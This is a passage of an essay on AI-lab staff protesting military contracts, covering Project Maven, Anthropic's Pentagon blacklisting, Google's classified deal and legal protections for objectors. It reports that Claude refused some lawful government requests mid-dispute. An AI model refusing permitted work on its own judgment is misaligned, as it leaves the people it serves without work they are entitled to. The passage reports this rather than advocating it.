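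Turner reasoned this way when he tried to influence Google. He thought the company would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but would care if it lost ten of its hardest-to-replace people. He eventually decided he might need only one person, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project.

The argument that refusal changes nothing because the company can hire someone else also fails if most of the possible replacements refuse too. And even a brief delay may matter if a court or parliament is about to decide whether the system is lawful.

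Being replaceable can also be a reason to stay. If George's rival would cut corners, George might make the laboratory safer by taking the job. An engineer who stays for this reason should be able to point to decisions she has changed, because otherwise she is doing the same work her replacement would have done.

### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

Project Maven used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon's targeting work. In 2018 roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it, and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google did not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Turner says the principles led Google to drop its bid for a separate $10 billion contract.

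The protest had more effect on Google than on how the American military fights. After Google withdrew, the Pentagon found another contractor, and the military now uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to help identify possible targets. But in March 2026, the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had backed out in 2018.

The pledge lasted less than seven years. In February 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles, in an update that Hassabis co-wrote. He pointed out that the world had changed since Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and that several companies' advanced models were now widely available. He later told staff that the principles had not changed. Turner replies that deleting a list of things a company will not do changes its principles. That seems right, although Google may apply the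 new principles strictly in some cases. Google could easily remove the old list because it was a voluntary promise that no customer or regulator could enforce.

DeepMind staff had kept objecting. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reports that in May 2024, 200 of them, about 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter asking it to drop its military contracts. By then, organising had become harder. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the 2018 protest.

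### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to keep limits of the kind Google had given up. Anthropic was the first developer to deploy such an advanced model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. That September, the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses". According to a later court filing, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

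The Pentagon worried mainly that Claude might refuse a lawful task mid-operation. The PJ Media opinion piece *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) notes that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. A dispute over a sensitive operation abroad added to the concern. Officials objected to restrictions that Anthropic openly described, and did not claim that the company had secretly tampered with the model.

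Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he accepted that the military, not private companies, must make operational decisions. He thought Anthropic's two general exclusions did not interfere with those decisions. But if a commander wanted to use Claude in an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would already have made that operational decision.

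The Internet Governance Project's *What everyone is missing about Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) criticises both the company and the Pentagon, arguing that flexible rules on military AI weaken human judgement in ways that are hard to notice, and that Anthropic helped cause the dispute by treating safety as something to program into the model. It also calls for rules that would not leave a single company to take a stand alone.

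On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. In March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its own staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and forbade contractors to use them in work for the department. A customer may reasonably cancel a contract for software that will not do what it wants, but the designation also limits what other companies can use. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

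Two courts have ruled on the designation, under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the version based on a law that defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She held that a company openly enforcing its contract was not an adversary, and that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other version of the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The law covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)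 reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble. They also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing its terms. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress had meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

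Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the September ruling stands, a company that builds ethical limits into its software risks exclusion from defence work even if it is completely honest about them.

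During the dispute, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their own companies to refuse the same two uses, and warned that the government was trying to make each company fear that another would give in. The letter was an attempt to defeat the argument from replaceability, since the Pentagon could easily replace one supplier but not all the leading ones.

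It failed almost at once. OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and xAI also accepted the Pentagon's terms. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Each agreement made the Pentagon less dependent on companies that had not signed.

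### Google's contract and its limits

Google was among the eight. On 27 April, DeepMind staff sent the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, the letter that about 600 employees signed. They asked him to reject all classified work, because otherwise harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". This request went well beyond Anthropic's two exclusions. Turner signed although he thought the letter set the wrong limit. Google signed the agreement a day after the letter was sent, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*.

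Google and OpenAI have not published their full contracts, so the comparison below relies on press reports and on lawyers' readings of the known parts.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract | Google's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses except two | All lawful uses | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden | Apparently a binding limit on some kinds | "Should not be used for" this |
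| Autonomous weapons | Forbidden if lethal | OpenAI claims the same limit as Anthropic, but some analysts see wide loopholes | "Should not be used for" these without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Safety filters | Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks | No known duty to remove them | Google must change them if the government asks |

The people who left Google over the agreement had several reasons to think its limits would not work. Experts told Fortune that the phrase "should not be used for" places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google also cannot veto a use it dislikes, and Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, reads the contract as obliging Google to remove any safeguard that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. The requirement of "appropriate" human oversight is as vague as the Pentagon's own phrase about human judgment,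 so an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds might satisfy it.

Even a strict rule would be hard to enforce on a classified network. In an ordinary online service, customers send requests to the AI company's computers, where the company can check for misuse. Turner's managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would get only this sort of access. Turner thinks Google is more likely to install servers inside a military facility, with no connection to Google's own systems. The Pentagon could then use Gemini to pick targets or build profiles of protesters without Google seeing the requests. He also doubts that anyone trained to notice deception by the model would be monitoring its reasoning there.

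This complaint is partly a guess about how the network operates, but Kirsch made it too. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have "limited visibility" into how the Pentagon deploys its AI, IBTimes UK reports. Both men object that nobody at Google could find out whether the military has broken the limits. Neither has shown that it has, and the BBC's reporting does not establish that Gemini selects targets.

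In reply, Google told Business Insider that it remains committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight" (*A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal*, 2026). It also told the BBC that it reviews its public-sector contracts through a consistent process, has dedicated channels for employees' concerns and forbids retaliation.

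The review process does sometimes stop a project. In February, Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The reviewers knew what those drones were for, but a contract that allows any lawful purpose gives them no particular purpose to assess. In its public replies, Google has not explained how it would learn about a harmful use after the software enters the network.

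### What objecting, organising and resigning achieved

Turner first objected internally. In late February and March, he posted messages to colleagues, wrote memos to Google's lawyers and collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Dean. Senior managers told him not to worry because Google would not sign. He then used holiday time to write a 25-page proposal for a seven-seat body that would review government contracts. The body could delay a contract by at most ten days. Google's leaders could overrule it, but would have to disclose this to AI staff in a yearly report. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal. Turner never received an assessment, and the company signed.

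This took up Turner's time, but he kept his job. It achieved little inside the company beyond showing that many colleagues shared his view. His efforts may have had more effect outside. In March he persuaded several colleagues, including Dean, to sign a brief from AI researchers supporting Anthropic in court. A former official told the New York Times that the Google signatures had added to some officials' doubts about the company. Turner believes he contributed to these doubts, which is plausible because he had recruited nearly half of the 18 DeepMind signatories, but any delay was short.

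Collective action achieved the most in 2018 and much less in 2026. The 2026 letter began with about 600 names and grew to around 1,000, a quarter of the total for Maven. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that some staff did not know about the letter, or even the contract, because Google had not announced the contract internally. Layoffs had also weakened employees' position. And the government had just blacklisted Anthropic, whereas in 2018 Google could drop one contract without obvious danger to the rest of its business. Two protests are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

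OpenAI's staff did a little better. Researchers protested, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Chief executive Sam Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it, though OpenAI kept the contract. The boycott probably helped, because customers can cost a company money without risking their jobs.

Those who resigned over Google's agreement gave up the most. Turner left in June without another job and turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android software, also resigned, and wrote to colleagues that management had "lost its moral compass" (TechRadar, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Kirsch and Liguori followed in October. Liguori had used sick leave and holiday to stop work for a time after the agreement in April.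 She also objected to Google's work for Israel's military. In Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026), she says such technology makes it easier to "escalate the brutality of war".

None of these departures is known to have changed the contract, but they made its terms harder to ignore because people who have left a company can criticise it more freely. Even so, Liguori's contract still restricted what she could tell the BBC. According to Financial Express, several DeepMind employees had resigned over the agreements by late October. Google could replace that few people, and those who resigned gave up whatever influence they had inside the company.

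Dean left in August. Turner welcomed his departure as honouring the 2018 pledge, but accepts that no public evidence connects it to the Pentagon. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes other troubles at DeepMind that summer, when Hassabis also stepped down as chief executive to become chairman. If Dean had threatened to leave before Google signed the agreement, he would have tested Turner's theory that one irreplaceable person could stop it. Because the final terms contained no binding concessions, Turner thinks Dean made no such threat.

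The law gives objectors limited protection. Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, though not for an illegal one. Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, fraud or specific dangers, so they do little for someone who objects to a lawful contract. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but it excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, but it may not cover a protest about what a customer does with the product. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud-computing contract with Israel.

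British whistleblowing law has a similar gap. It protects workers who reveal crimes, breaches of legal duties or dangers to health and safety, if they reasonably believe this is in the public interest. Liguori told the BBC that staff in her position feared retaliation and felt watched. Google says its policies prevent retaliation. Such a policy may protect an employee who asks a critical question, but it doesn't oblige the company to find her other work if she refuses to continue.

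New Jersey's supreme court ruled on a refusal of this kind in 1980. Grace Pierce, a doctor at a drug company, had objected to testing a medicine that contained saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. She resigned after the company took her off the project and, as she saw it, demoted her. The court held that a company may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate a clear public policy, and that a professional code can sometimes express such a policy. But Pierce lost because the judges thought she had relied on her own conscience rather than a specific rule. An engineer who refused to work on a lawful weapon would face the same difficulty, since none of the four main engineering codes clearly forbids such work.
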